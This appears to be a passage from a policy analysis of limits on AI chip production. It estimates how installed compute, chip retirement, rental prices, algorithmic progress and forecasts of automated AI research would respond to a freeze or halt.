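A production cap does not affect chips that factories have already shipped. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and later cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, before they reach a cloud company.

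Shortages of electricity can make the wait longer. Epoch AI notes that expensive chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, said the company always considers whether customers will put its chips into service on time, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

With production growing 2.5 times a year, 80% of the computing power sold is running if the lag between sale and installation is one quarter, and 63% if it is two. Of the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, between 11 and 20 million would not yet be installed. If production halted then, the computing power in use would rise by 26% with the shorter lag, or 58% with the longer one, as companies installed the chips they had already bought.

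If each chip worked for six years after its owner switched it on, the running stock would take about four and a half years with the one-quarter lag, and nearly five and a half with the two-quarter lag, to fall back to its level on the day of the halt. At a loss rate of 0.3, the one-quarter lag would postpone the decline by only about a year.

A treaty could count these chips against the quotas, but inspectors would then have to find out how many there were and where they were kept, which is the kind of search that monitoring factories was supposed to avoid.

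### Counting chips or counting computing power

All the results so far assume a cap measured in H100-equivalents. A cap on the number of chips would be easier to check, since inspectors could count packages as they left the factory, but it would restrict computing power much less.

Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of accelerators sold per quarter rose by 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million, according to Epoch AI's quarterly table. Their computing power rose 2.9-fold, from 1.4 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. The table predates the correction to Amazon's Trainium2 figures, but the result is nearly the same without Amazon's chips, with the number sold up 13% and computing power up 2.9-fold. Freezing the number of chips sold per quarter would therefore have prevented very little of that year's growth in computing power.

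That year was unusual because Nvidia was replacing the H100 with the far more powerful Blackwell generation. Epoch AI finds that over a longer period, the performance of each chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued while the number of chips made each year was frozen, annual production in H100-equivalents would grow at the same rate. With six-year chip lives, the stock would be 19 times its starting size after five years, compared with 5.2 times if production were frozen in H100-equivalents. To keep the total computing power of each year's new chips constant, a council that counted chips would have to cut its quota by more than a third every year.

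The rate of 1.6 could turn out too high, because part of the past gain came from calculating with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for number formats to shrink further. Chip designers would also have less revenue to pay for research. The rate could instead turn out too low, because a limit on the number of chips would give every manufacturer a strong reason to put as much computing power as possible into each one.

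Manufacturers could also argue about what counts as one chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI counts packages and gets 3 million. A company under a quota would prefer to count packages, and could then try to fit four pieces of silicon into each one.

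Counting in H100-equivalents avoids that dispute but requires choosing what to measure. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, while the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, the choice rarely matters much because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as long.

The H100-equivalent also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matters more. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that 8-bit computing power had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown by a factor of 4.6. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, and a cap on H100-equivalents would not have restricted that improvement. A council could change its unit to include memory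 and links, but designers would then have a reason to improve whatever the new unit left out.

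## Why chips are kept longer when new ones are scarce

A limit on production would give owners much less reason to retire chips that still work, because fewer better chips, or none, would be available to replace them. This weakens the case for watching only the factories, which assumes that owners would keep retiring chips at the old rate.

### From fewer new chips to fewer retirements

Most chips are retired because newer chips make them obsolete. A halt in production would affect an owner's decision to keep a chip by changing the rent the chip earns and the profit from the best other use of its power and space.

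Rents would rise, or at least fall more slowly, because customers who would have rented new chips would have to compete for old ones. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the rent on an installed rack lies between the cost of keeping it running and what the customer would pay to produce the same hour of computing itself. The upper limit matters when the customer is a company like Microsoft that builds its own data centers. Under a halt, Microsoft could still put up the buildings but couldn't buy new chips to fill them, so rents could climb to whatever the computing was worth to the customer.

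The profit from other uses would shrink at the same time. Even where power is short, an owner who removed A100s but couldn't buy newer chips would be left with an empty hall.

Some chips whose rent had fallen below their running costs would therefore become worth running again. Owners would also repair cards they would once have thrown away. Eventually, they would retire only the chips that nobody could repair or that would cost more to repair than they could still earn.

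A freeze would have a weaker effect than a halt, because the installed stock would keep growing. Rents on old chips might keep falling unless demand grew faster than the stock, and owners short of electricity could still replace old chips with new ones.

### A chip due to retire in year five

Suppose a cloud company rents out an accelerator for $1.20 an hour in the chip's fourth year (all figures here are invented). As long as factories keep making better chips, the rent falls by a quarter each year, and the company could earn 20 cents an hour more by replacing the chip with a new one. The chip's running cost, including routine repairs, rises each year as the hardware wears. If production halts at the end of year four, the rent stays at $1.20 and the company has no new chip to install.

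| Year | Running cost per hour | Rent if production continues | Gain from keeping the chip | Rent after a halt | Gain from keeping the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.55 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $1.20 | $0.65 |
| 6 | $0.70 | $0.68 | −$0.22 | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| 7 | $0.90 | $0.51 | −$0.59 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 8 | $1.15 | $0.38 | −$0.97 | $1.20 | $0.05 |
| 9 | $1.45 | $0.28 | −$1.37 | $1.20 | −$0.25 |

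The company retires the chip at the end of year five if production continues, but keeps it until the end of year eight if production halts. In year six, the difference between the two cases is 72 cents, of which 52 cents comes from the higher rent and 20 cents from the lack of a replacement.

The halt also makes the company more willing to repair cards. Suppose a part fails at the start of year six and costs $3,000 to fix. If production continues, the company discards the card, which it was about to retire anyway. After a halt, the card could still earn about $7,400 above its running costs by the end of year eight, so the company pays for the repair. It would not pay for the same repair at the start of year eight, when the card has only about $440 left to earn.

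Rents might rise after a halt instead of staying level. If they rose by 10% a year and running costs kept climbing in the same pattern, the company would keep the chip until the end of year 11.

A brief shortage lengthens chip lives much less than a lasting slowdown in the supply of better chips, which is what a production limit would cause. The A100's actual rent is $1.30 an hour and falling by 18% a year. At that rate, it would reach the chip's running cost in 5.8 years. A single rise of 38% would add only 1.6 years if the rent then went back to falling at the same rate. If the rent instead fell from $1.30 by 9% a year, the A100 would be worth running for more than six extra years.

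### Old cars under stricter rules for new ones

Economists have studied the same effect in cars. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Howard Gruenspecht. When stricter fuel-economy rules make new cars more expensive, more people want used cars, which raises used-car prices. Owners then put off scrapping old cars, so the rules save less fuel than regulators expected. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect.

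To measure it, Jacobsen and van Benthem combined US vehicle registrations from 1999 to 2009 with monthly valuations of used cars. They followed each model up to age 19 and counted a car as scrapped when it disappeared from the register, though about 5% of those cars had gone abroad. The share scrapped each year rose with age, from 1.6% of two-year-old cars to more than 14% of 19-year-old cars.

Simply comparing used-car prices with scrapping rates would understate how much higher prices reduce scrapping, because other factors affect both. If mechanics' wages rise, for example, owners scrap more cars and the remaining ones become scarcer and more expensive, so prices and scrapping rise together. Jacobsen and van Benthem therefore used changes in the price of gasoline, which affect the price of a used car but not the cost of repairing it. Each $1 increase per gallon raised the price of the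 most efficient quarter of used models by about $1,400 relative to the least efficient quarter. It also changed the number of efficient cars scrapped relative to inefficient ones by 16%.

From these shifts they estimated that a 1% rise in a used car's value lowers its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7%. Owners scrapped 4% of ten-year-old cars each year, so a 10% rise in value would reduce that to about 3.7%. The estimate was 0.9% for cars under ten years old and 0.6% for older ones. In a simplified model of the US fleet, delayed scrapping cancelled 13 to 16% of the fuel savings expected from a stricter standard.

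A loss of about a seventh leaves most of a fuel-economy rule's effect intact. But such a rule only makes new cars somewhat more expensive, whereas a halt would make new accelerators unavailable at any price. Another difference is that owners scrap cars when repairs would cost more than the car is worth, while many retired accelerators need no repair, so higher rents could keep a larger share of them in service.

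### The rise in rents in 2026

Recent rental prices are a test of part of this reasoning. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

Those prices are the midpoints of ranges from a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The ranges in SemiAnalysis's price history are $1.45 to $1.95 for October and $2.00 to $2.70 for March. By April the midpoint was $2.40, close to its mid-2024 level but about a fifth below its early 2023 level.

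SemiAnalysis's composite index, which mixes spot and contract prices, shows no such rise. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Zeoli gives a spot price of $2.75 for September 14, which appears to come from the same index. Comparing October's contract price with September's spot price would give a 62% increase that neither series shows. The two series probably differ because sellers of on-demand computing seldom change their prices. When demand rises, their chips sell out first, as H100s had by February.

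H100 rents had clearly stopped falling by the autumn, but other measures give different levels, so the size of the rise depends on the measure. On the trading platform Ornn, the price rose by 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). During that month, it moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

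CoreWeave gives a similar account of older chips. Its executives said in *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that average A100 prices had risen during 2025 and that H100 prices had ended the year within 10% of where they began. In August, they said in *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that prices for earlier generations were at or above where they had been years earlier. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* reports that the company had raised prices across its products by about 25% in July, partly because components cost more. CoreWeave has an interest in telling investors that old chips hold their value, but the independent surveys also show that prices had stopped falling.

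Customers have also committed to old chips for years to come. SemiAnalysis reports that some renewed H100 contracts through 2028, and that some paid the same rate they agreed to two or three years earlier. CoreWeave's A100 contract runs until 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the A100's continued profitability to power constraints and older infrastructure.

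This evidence supports the claim that scarcity raises rents on old chips better than the claim that higher rents keep those chips in use longer. Even at $1.70 an hour, an H100 rented for about four times its running cost. Few owners with power to spare would have retired one at that price, so the increase mostly added to their profits. Higher rents might have kept older chips that were closer to retirement in use, but Google still shut down its last P100s in September 2026, during the shortage.

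### Rising demand and growing supply

The shortage of 2026 arose while factories were making more computing power than ever. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. This rough comparison suggests that growing demand caused most of the shortage.

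SemiAnalysis points to the same cause. Annualized revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter, and software agents that work through long tasks used far more computing than chatbots had. Supply problems made the shortage worse. Contract prices for some types of computer memory were heading toward four or five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centers. AI labs also renewed the contracts on their H100s, so those chips never came back onto the market.

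Data from 2026 don't directly measure scarcity caused by a production limit, but they do show that rents on old chips can rise even while supply grows quickly. With the same growth in demand and no new chips, rents would presumably have risen further. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, which would leave a lot of room for rents to rise before customers cut back.

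There is some reason to doubt that estimate. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that AI use surged during the year while spending growth slowed sharply, because cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed token prices down. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Chip owners' income depends on spending, so a tenfold rise in token use could raise what customers will pay for old chips by much less than tenfold.

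By late 2026, the largest rent increases were for newer chips. The spot rent for a B200 rose by 28% between May and November, much more than rents for the H100 and A100, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Where power is short, this can lead owners to retire old chips sooner. The earlier comparison of chips filling one megawatt implies that each extra dollar of hourly rent on a GB300 raises the value of the power used by one A100 by 38 cents an hour. Unless the A100's own rent rises by as much, its owner has a stronger reason to replace it, provided that new chips are for sale. A halt would remove that option, so owners might keep old chips longer under a halt than they did in 2026.

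### China under US export controls

China has faced something closer to a limit on supply. The US government restricted sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, and later those of the H800 and H20. These rules limited sales of new chips but did not stop Chinese companies from running the ones they already had.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialized in repairing the banned Nvidia models, and that one in Shenzhen handled up to 500 a month. Owners clearly thought the chips were worth repairing. But Nvidia could not service products it was not allowed to sell in China, so some of this work was repairs that Nvidia would have handled in other countries. The existence of these shops also doesn't show how many extra years the chips lasted.

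Chinese developers also kept using older chips for important work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the US government banned exports of that chip to China. But those H800s were less than two years old, so an American company would probably have kept them too.

Chinese companies also had ways to get computing power that a worldwide limit would close off, including smuggling. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, mentions allegations that the company Megaspeed smuggled advanced AI chips into China.

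Another was renting chips abroad, including in Southeast Asia. The US government restricted this remote access in November 2026, and cloud companies cut off Chinese customers. The head of General Compute, one of these cloud companies, estimated that this might free about one gigawatt of capacity for others, two-thirds of the power CoreWeave had in use in mid-2026. On-demand rents dipped once and then held steady, so other customers seem to have taken up the capacity easily.

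Chinese factories also make accelerators. Huawei designs its own. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia and China's "compute gap."

With all these alternatives, a Chinese owner had less reason to keep an old chip running than any owner would have under a worldwide halt. The lack of official parts and service may also have shortened some chips' lives. A better test would compare how long Chinese and American owners kept the same model. Until someone collects those figures, the evidence from China supports the claim that scarcity encourages repair, but doesn't show how much it affects when owners retire their chips.

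### What would still remove chips

High rents don't keep every chip in use. In the example above, the rent never falls after the halt, but the owner still retires the chip in year eight because of rising repair costs. A hidden defect, like the corroding resistors in the Titan supercomputer, could make many chips fail much sooner.

Spare parts could run short too. Electronics suppliers could still provide fans and power components, but replacements for failed processors and memory stacks would have to come from the factories that the limit covers. Owners would probably strip some broken cards to repair others. If a treaty counted spare processors and memory against production quotas, repairs would compete with new accelerators, and owners would repair fewer broken cards.

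Software support may end as well, unless Nvidia extends it. Google's withdrawal of the P100 shows that a shortage of new chips doesn't keep every old model in a commercial cloud. But the P100 was about nine years old by then, and an argument based on short chip lives works only if chips are retired sooner than that.

A fall in demand for AI would have the largest effect, because it would reverse the whole process. Rents would drop, fewer old chips would cover their running costs, and owners would switch more of them off. There were a few early signs of spare capacity in late 2026. In *AI*, a newsletter post on SpaceX's rental business, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic returned chips and that SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups are trying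 to sublet servers they don't need.

Rental indexes had not fallen by early December. Сизов reports that over three months, SemiAnalysis's price for a B200 rose from $5.52 to $6.62, and Ornn's rose from $6.38 to $8.92. Even if demand collapsed, an owner who expected it to recover could store idle chips instead of scrapping them. Storage would be more likely after a halt in production, because the chips could not be replaced. A slump could therefore reduce the computing power in use for a few years while leaving most of the chips available to use again.

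### How large the effect would have to be

Suppose governments want a production halt to halve installed computing power within five years, and chips normally retire at exactly five years. The table applies the stock equations to an industry that had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and assumes every owner extends chip lives by the same amount once production stops.

| Extra years of service | Computing power left after five years | Time until half is gone |
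|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 61% | 5.3 years |
| 2 | 85% | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 95% | 7.3 years |

Keeping chips only nine months longer would defeat the plan. Half of the computing power is less than nine months old when the halt begins and wouldn't normally be retired until near the end of the five years, so the extension would keep it in service past the end. The three extra years in the worked example would keep almost all of the computing power in service. If chips ordinarily lasted only three years, owners would have to keep them about 2.7 years longer for half of the computing power to remain.

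The car estimates give another way to judge whether an effect of this size is plausible. Suppose a fifth of chips ordinarily retire each year, whatever their age. For half to survive five years, that rate would have to fall to 13%. If chip owners responded to prices as car owners do, the value of a used chip would have to rise by 86% to cause that drop. If a chip's value rose in proportion to what it earned after running costs, the rent for an A100 that rents for $1.30 an hour and costs 41 cents an hour to run would have to rise by 59%, to about $2.07. Buyers would also have to expect the increase to last. Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose by 38% in five months while production was still growing, so a 59% rise under a halt seems quite plausible. This is only a rough guide, since the car study measured much smaller price changes and a different kind of machine.

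A quota meant only to replace retired chips has even less room for error. If the council bases it on a five-year life and owners start keeping chips for eight, the stock eventually settles 60% above the intended level, and factory inspections can't show that retirements have slowed.

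## How much AI development the installed stock can support

A production limit that shrank the installed stock would slow AI development only if it left developers short of chips. The largest training run with a public estimate occupied about 1% of the stock. Developers also get more out of the same chips every year, so AI could keep advancing while the world's computing power shrank.

A developer planning a training run can use only its usable compute, the part of the stock it can devote to that run. Better methods let it do more with the same chips, which raises its effective compute. If a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents and new methods halve the number of operations needed for a given result, it can do what would previously have taken 2 million.

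### One large run compared with the stock

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶, the highest figure in a chart of notable models by Our World in Data. The time that a group of chips needs for such a run is

time = operations / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. At 40% utilization, 15 million H100-equivalents, the total that Epoch AI gave in January 2026, would finish the run in 44 hours. They could do about 200 such runs a year, and a tenth of them could do 20.

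The stock has since grown. By the estimates given earlier, 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of 2026. They could repeat Astra's training in 16 to 20 hours, or about 440 to 560 times a year, and a tenth of them could repeat it about 50 times a year.

The estimate of Astra's training computation could be far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's most reliable estimates can be wrong by a factor of three and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. But even if Astra took 31 times the estimated computation, the running stock could train it at least 14 times a year. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest, so another developer may have done a larger training run.

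Public statements give a rough check on the estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. *GPT 6*, an online log of statements about the model, reports that OpenAI's chief executive said in March 2026 that the company was training a new model, probably Astra, at its first site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at the time to be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, close to what 100,000 Blackwell GPUs provide. At 40% utilization, the run would take 110 days there, which fits a September release.

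Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Astra's training used little more than 1% of the total. Over 99% of the chips running at the end of 2026 would have to go out of service before only 250,000 H100-equivalents were left. That would take more than 16 years even at the loss rate of 0.3 a year in Epoch AI's GATE model, which is much higher than the rate at which chips break down.

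Developers could therefore keep repeating the largest training runs of 2026 long after a halt in chip production, though the halt might stop them from doing much larger ones. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI finds growth of about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. At those rates, a single run would need the whole installed stock within three or four years.

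### Which chips a developer can use

The calculation for the whole stock treats the world's accelerators as one machine, but they are spread over many sites and owners, belong to different generations, and are already being used for other work.

Location matters because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, which is easiest at a single site. The computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In late May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Astra's training in 36 days. Epoch AI projected that Prometheus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site would each reach about 1 million by November. A site of that size could do a run four times as large as Astra's in 110 days.

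Sites could still grow under a production limit, because companies could construct new buildings and fill them with existing chips. Epoch AI's projections include three sites that would together hold about 9 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. If chip production stopped at the end of 2026, companies would still have 11 to 20 million H100-equivalents they had bought but not installed. Those chips could fill all three sites if their owners agreed to put them there.

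Mixing generations in one run is inefficient because the faster chips must wait for older ones, which have less memory and slower links. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also need different software from Nvidia's GPUs. Age is the smaller obstacle, because chips more than two years old make up only about 16% of the computing power ever sold, and a developer could leave them out.

National borders can make the usable part of the stock much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A tenth of the stock would be enough for dozens of Astra-sized runs a year if it were all in one place. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 and would need seven months for one such run.

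Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, counting both owned and rented chips. The last column shows how long each developer would need to repeat Astra's training if it used all of that computing power.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Days for one Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 16 |
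| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 23 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 28 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 45 |

The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind may have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Together, the five developers used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million then running. The rest served Google's and Meta's recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller language-model developers, and models for images, biology and robotics. Much of this work could continue on fewer chips, or stop, if a leading developer paid enough for the hardware.

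### Moving chips from customers to training

Developers use accelerators both to build new models and to run finished ones for customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about equally between the two. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developing its models therefore took at least twice the computation of the final runs, but OpenAI could also have made those runs much larger with the computing it had.

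The 250,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene were 14% of what OpenAI used in December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that implied OpenAI's computing power would roughly quadruple during the year, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. If its fleet then stopped growing, OpenAI could still put half of it on one run for 110 days. That run would be 14 times as large as Astra's. Training runs usually grow four- to fivefold a year, so 14-fold growth takes a little under two years.

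A developer whose total computing power stopped growing at the end of 2026 could thus keep enlarging its training runs at the usual pace until the second half of 2028. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 analysis of why computing growth would slow. It expected that leading developers could increase training computation fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

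Such a run would be difficult. No single site will have 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so OpenAI would have to link several sites or move chips between them. It would also have fewer chips for research experiments and lose income from customers.

Rental prices give an estimate of the lost income. Astra's training is equivalent to 660 million hours of work on one H100. At the one-year contract price of $2.40 an hour in April 2026, those hours would rent for about $1.6 billion, a small part of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. A run 14 times as large would cost about $22 billion, and more if a halt drove up rents. OpenAI could pay for one such run but could hardly afford one every few months.

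A developer can also take over chips from someone else. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone provides more computing power than Abilene had when OpenAI was training there in March, and Anthropic obtained it without anyone making a new chip.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the computing power running at the end of 2025. If the world total had stopped growing then, they could in theory have increased their computing power five- to sevenfold by outbidding everyone else. If their use had grown fourfold a year, they would have run out of chips to take over after 14 to 16 months. Rising rents would probably have stopped them earlier, because the hospitals, banks and advertisers that held out longest would be those that valued their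 chips most.

### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that it reduces the computation needed for a given level of capability by 3- to 60-fold a year, which is a wide range. Other figures often quoted as evidence of algorithmic progress measure the price of using a finished model. Epoch AI finds that this price has fallen by 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that prices for a given level of performance were falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

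Prices also fall because chips get cheaper or competing companies accept smaller profits, so a 900-fold drop in price doesn't mean that the model needs 900 times less computation. Cheaper models also don't necessarily reduce the cost of training better ones. The bottom of Barnett's range, threefold a year, is therefore a safer starting point for calculations about training.

The figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply a 1.8-fold gain in how well the average H100-equivalent runs agents. That gain came mostly from new hardware. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that compares chips by their speed, their memory and the links between them.

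Such improvements could continue under a freeze measured in H100-equivalents. If the 1.8-fold gain were repeated every year, inference capacity would hold steady even if the stock lost 43% of its H100-equivalents annually. A halt would end these gains once companies had installed the chips they had already bought. After that, only better software could increase the remaining chips' output.

How long better software could make up for lost chips depends on both rates. If a fraction s of the stock remains after t years and efficiency grows by a factor a each year, then

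effective compute, relative to the start = s × aᵗ

When a is 3, effective compute keeps growing as long as the stock loses less than two-thirds of its computing power each year. The table applies the formula to a halt in chip production, using the retirement patterns from the earlier calculations. The two columns on the right assume algorithmic progress slows to a quarter of its speed, so efficiency triples every four years instead of every year.

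| Retirement | Fast progress, after 2 years | Fast progress, after 5 years | Slow progress, after 2 years | Slow progress, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip lasts 3 years | 5.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Every chip lasts 6 years | 8.8 | 146 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Loss rate of 0.3 a year | 4.9 | 54 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Loss rate of 0.01 a year | 8.8 | 231 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

With fast progress, losing chips hardly matters until almost all of them are gone. With slow progress and a loss rate of 0.3, progress nearly offsets the losses, and effective compute falls by 12% in five years. With slow progress and six-year chip lives, effective compute stays above its starting level until about three months before the last chips retire. Owners are unlikely to retire chips that quickly after production halts, because scarcity would lead them to keep their chips longer.

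Developers can also use existing chips to get better answers from models they have already trained. Suppose a model solves half of the programming problems it attempts, and an automatic test can recognize a correct solution. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, two attempts solve 75% of the problems for twice the computation, and three solve 88%. Repeated attempts work well for code and mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but less well for tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

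### How long a stop in growth would delay automation

The speed of algorithmic progress might depend on how much computing power researchers have. The AI Futures Project, a research group, includes this dependence in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it uses to predict when AI will reach two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

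The model multiplies a developer's computing power by the efficiency of its software to get effective compute. It divides the computing power in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders. Experiments and labor together produce research effort, which improves the software. The group estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires using measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

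In 2026, a member of the project used the model to estimate what would happen if computing power for training and experiments stopped growing. The table shows the results with the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters.

| Growth of computing power | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
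| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping at the start of 2027 would roughly quadruple the wait for an Automated Coder. Stopping at the start of 2029 would less than double the remaining wait, from about 1.2 years to 2.2.

The team member then worked out by hand why an early stop has such a large effect. The model assumes, partly from interviews and surveys of researchers, that ten times as much computing power for experiments gives 2.5 times as much research effort. Computing power for experiments was tripling each year, and the project expected it to be only doubling by 2030. On those assumptions, it raises research effort by a factor of

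2.5^(log₁₀ 3) = 1.55 a year

at first, and by 1.32 a year once growth has slowed to a doubling. More people add less. The model assumes that 100 times as much coding labor doubles research effort, and the team member raised this to a tripling to allow for additional researchers. With the workforce growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, labor raises research effort by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2.

Taking 1.4 for computing power and 1.15 for labor as typical values, computing power accounts for

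ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 70%

of the growth in research effort. If it stops growing, research effort grows at 30% of its former rate. Software progress does not slow at once, because on the day of the stop researchers have as many chips as they would have had anyway. It falls further behind each year as they miss the additional chips they would have received. Over the first 12 years, software improves at about half its usual speed on average.

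Hardware growth also no longer adds to effective compute directly. If hardware and software had each supplied half of the growth in effective compute, losing the hardware half and halving the software half would leave a quarter of that growth, which matches the fourfold delay.

This calculation leaves out research done by AI. Automated coders would shorten the delay by adding labor without requiring more people. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was doubling about every month. At that pace, it would grow 100-fold in seven months. But agents run on the same limited chips, and in the model, more coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold unless computing power for experiments also increases. The team member thought these effects might roughly cancel.

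### Why two years make so much difference

Stopping growth removes only the computing power that developers would have added later. At two- to threefold growth a year, a developer's computing power would grow four- to ninefold between 2027 and 2029. If growth stops in 2029, developers keep all of that increase, along with two more years of software improvements. In the model, the Automated Coder is then little more than a year away, so researchers lose only about one year of the growth they would have had before reaching it.

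A production limit would only loosely resemble the simulated stop, which holds a developer's computing power constant. Under a freeze, the installed stock would keep growing for years, so the delay would be shorter than in the simulation. After a halt, the computing power in use would rise at first, as companies installed chips they had already bought, and fall later. A developer could also offset part of the limit by taking over other companies' chips or by moving its own from serving customers to training. The 2039 date is therefore toward the late end of what a halt at the start of 2027 could achieve.

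No treaty could realistically begin that early, because 2027 is only weeks away and negotiations take longer. The 2029 result is more relevant to an agreement not yet negotiated. In that result, the delay is much smaller before the Automated Coder but considerable afterward.

The dates depend heavily on the model's settings. One setting determines how much easier or harder each doubling of the length of coding tasks is than the one before. A user who set each doubling to be equally hard got an Automated Coder in 2042 with no limit on computing power, which is later than the date Kokotajlo's settings give for a stop in 2027. AI Futures Project has since revised the model, and its forecasts have become slightly earlier. An earlier Automated Coder leaves less time for any limit to take effect, so the same stop would probably cause a shorter delay.

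### Whether algorithms will make large stocks unnecessary

Some participants in the debate over data-center moratoriums think any limit on hardware can only delay AI development, because researchers will eventually learn to do on a single machine what now takes a data center. One skeptic thought the world already had enough chips to produce superhuman AI, and guessed that ending all production of processors would make the wait for it 1.3 to 3 times as long.

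A server with eight H100s, running for a year at 40% utilization, performs about 10²³ operations, roughly 1/9,400 of the number needed to train Astra. If algorithmic progress cut the requirement threefold a year, such a server could train a model like Astra in a year after 8.3 years of progress. That would take 2.2 years if the requirement fell 60-fold a year, and 33 years if it fell threefold every four years. A long treaty could still be in force after 8.3 years, though the server would then only match a model from 2026.

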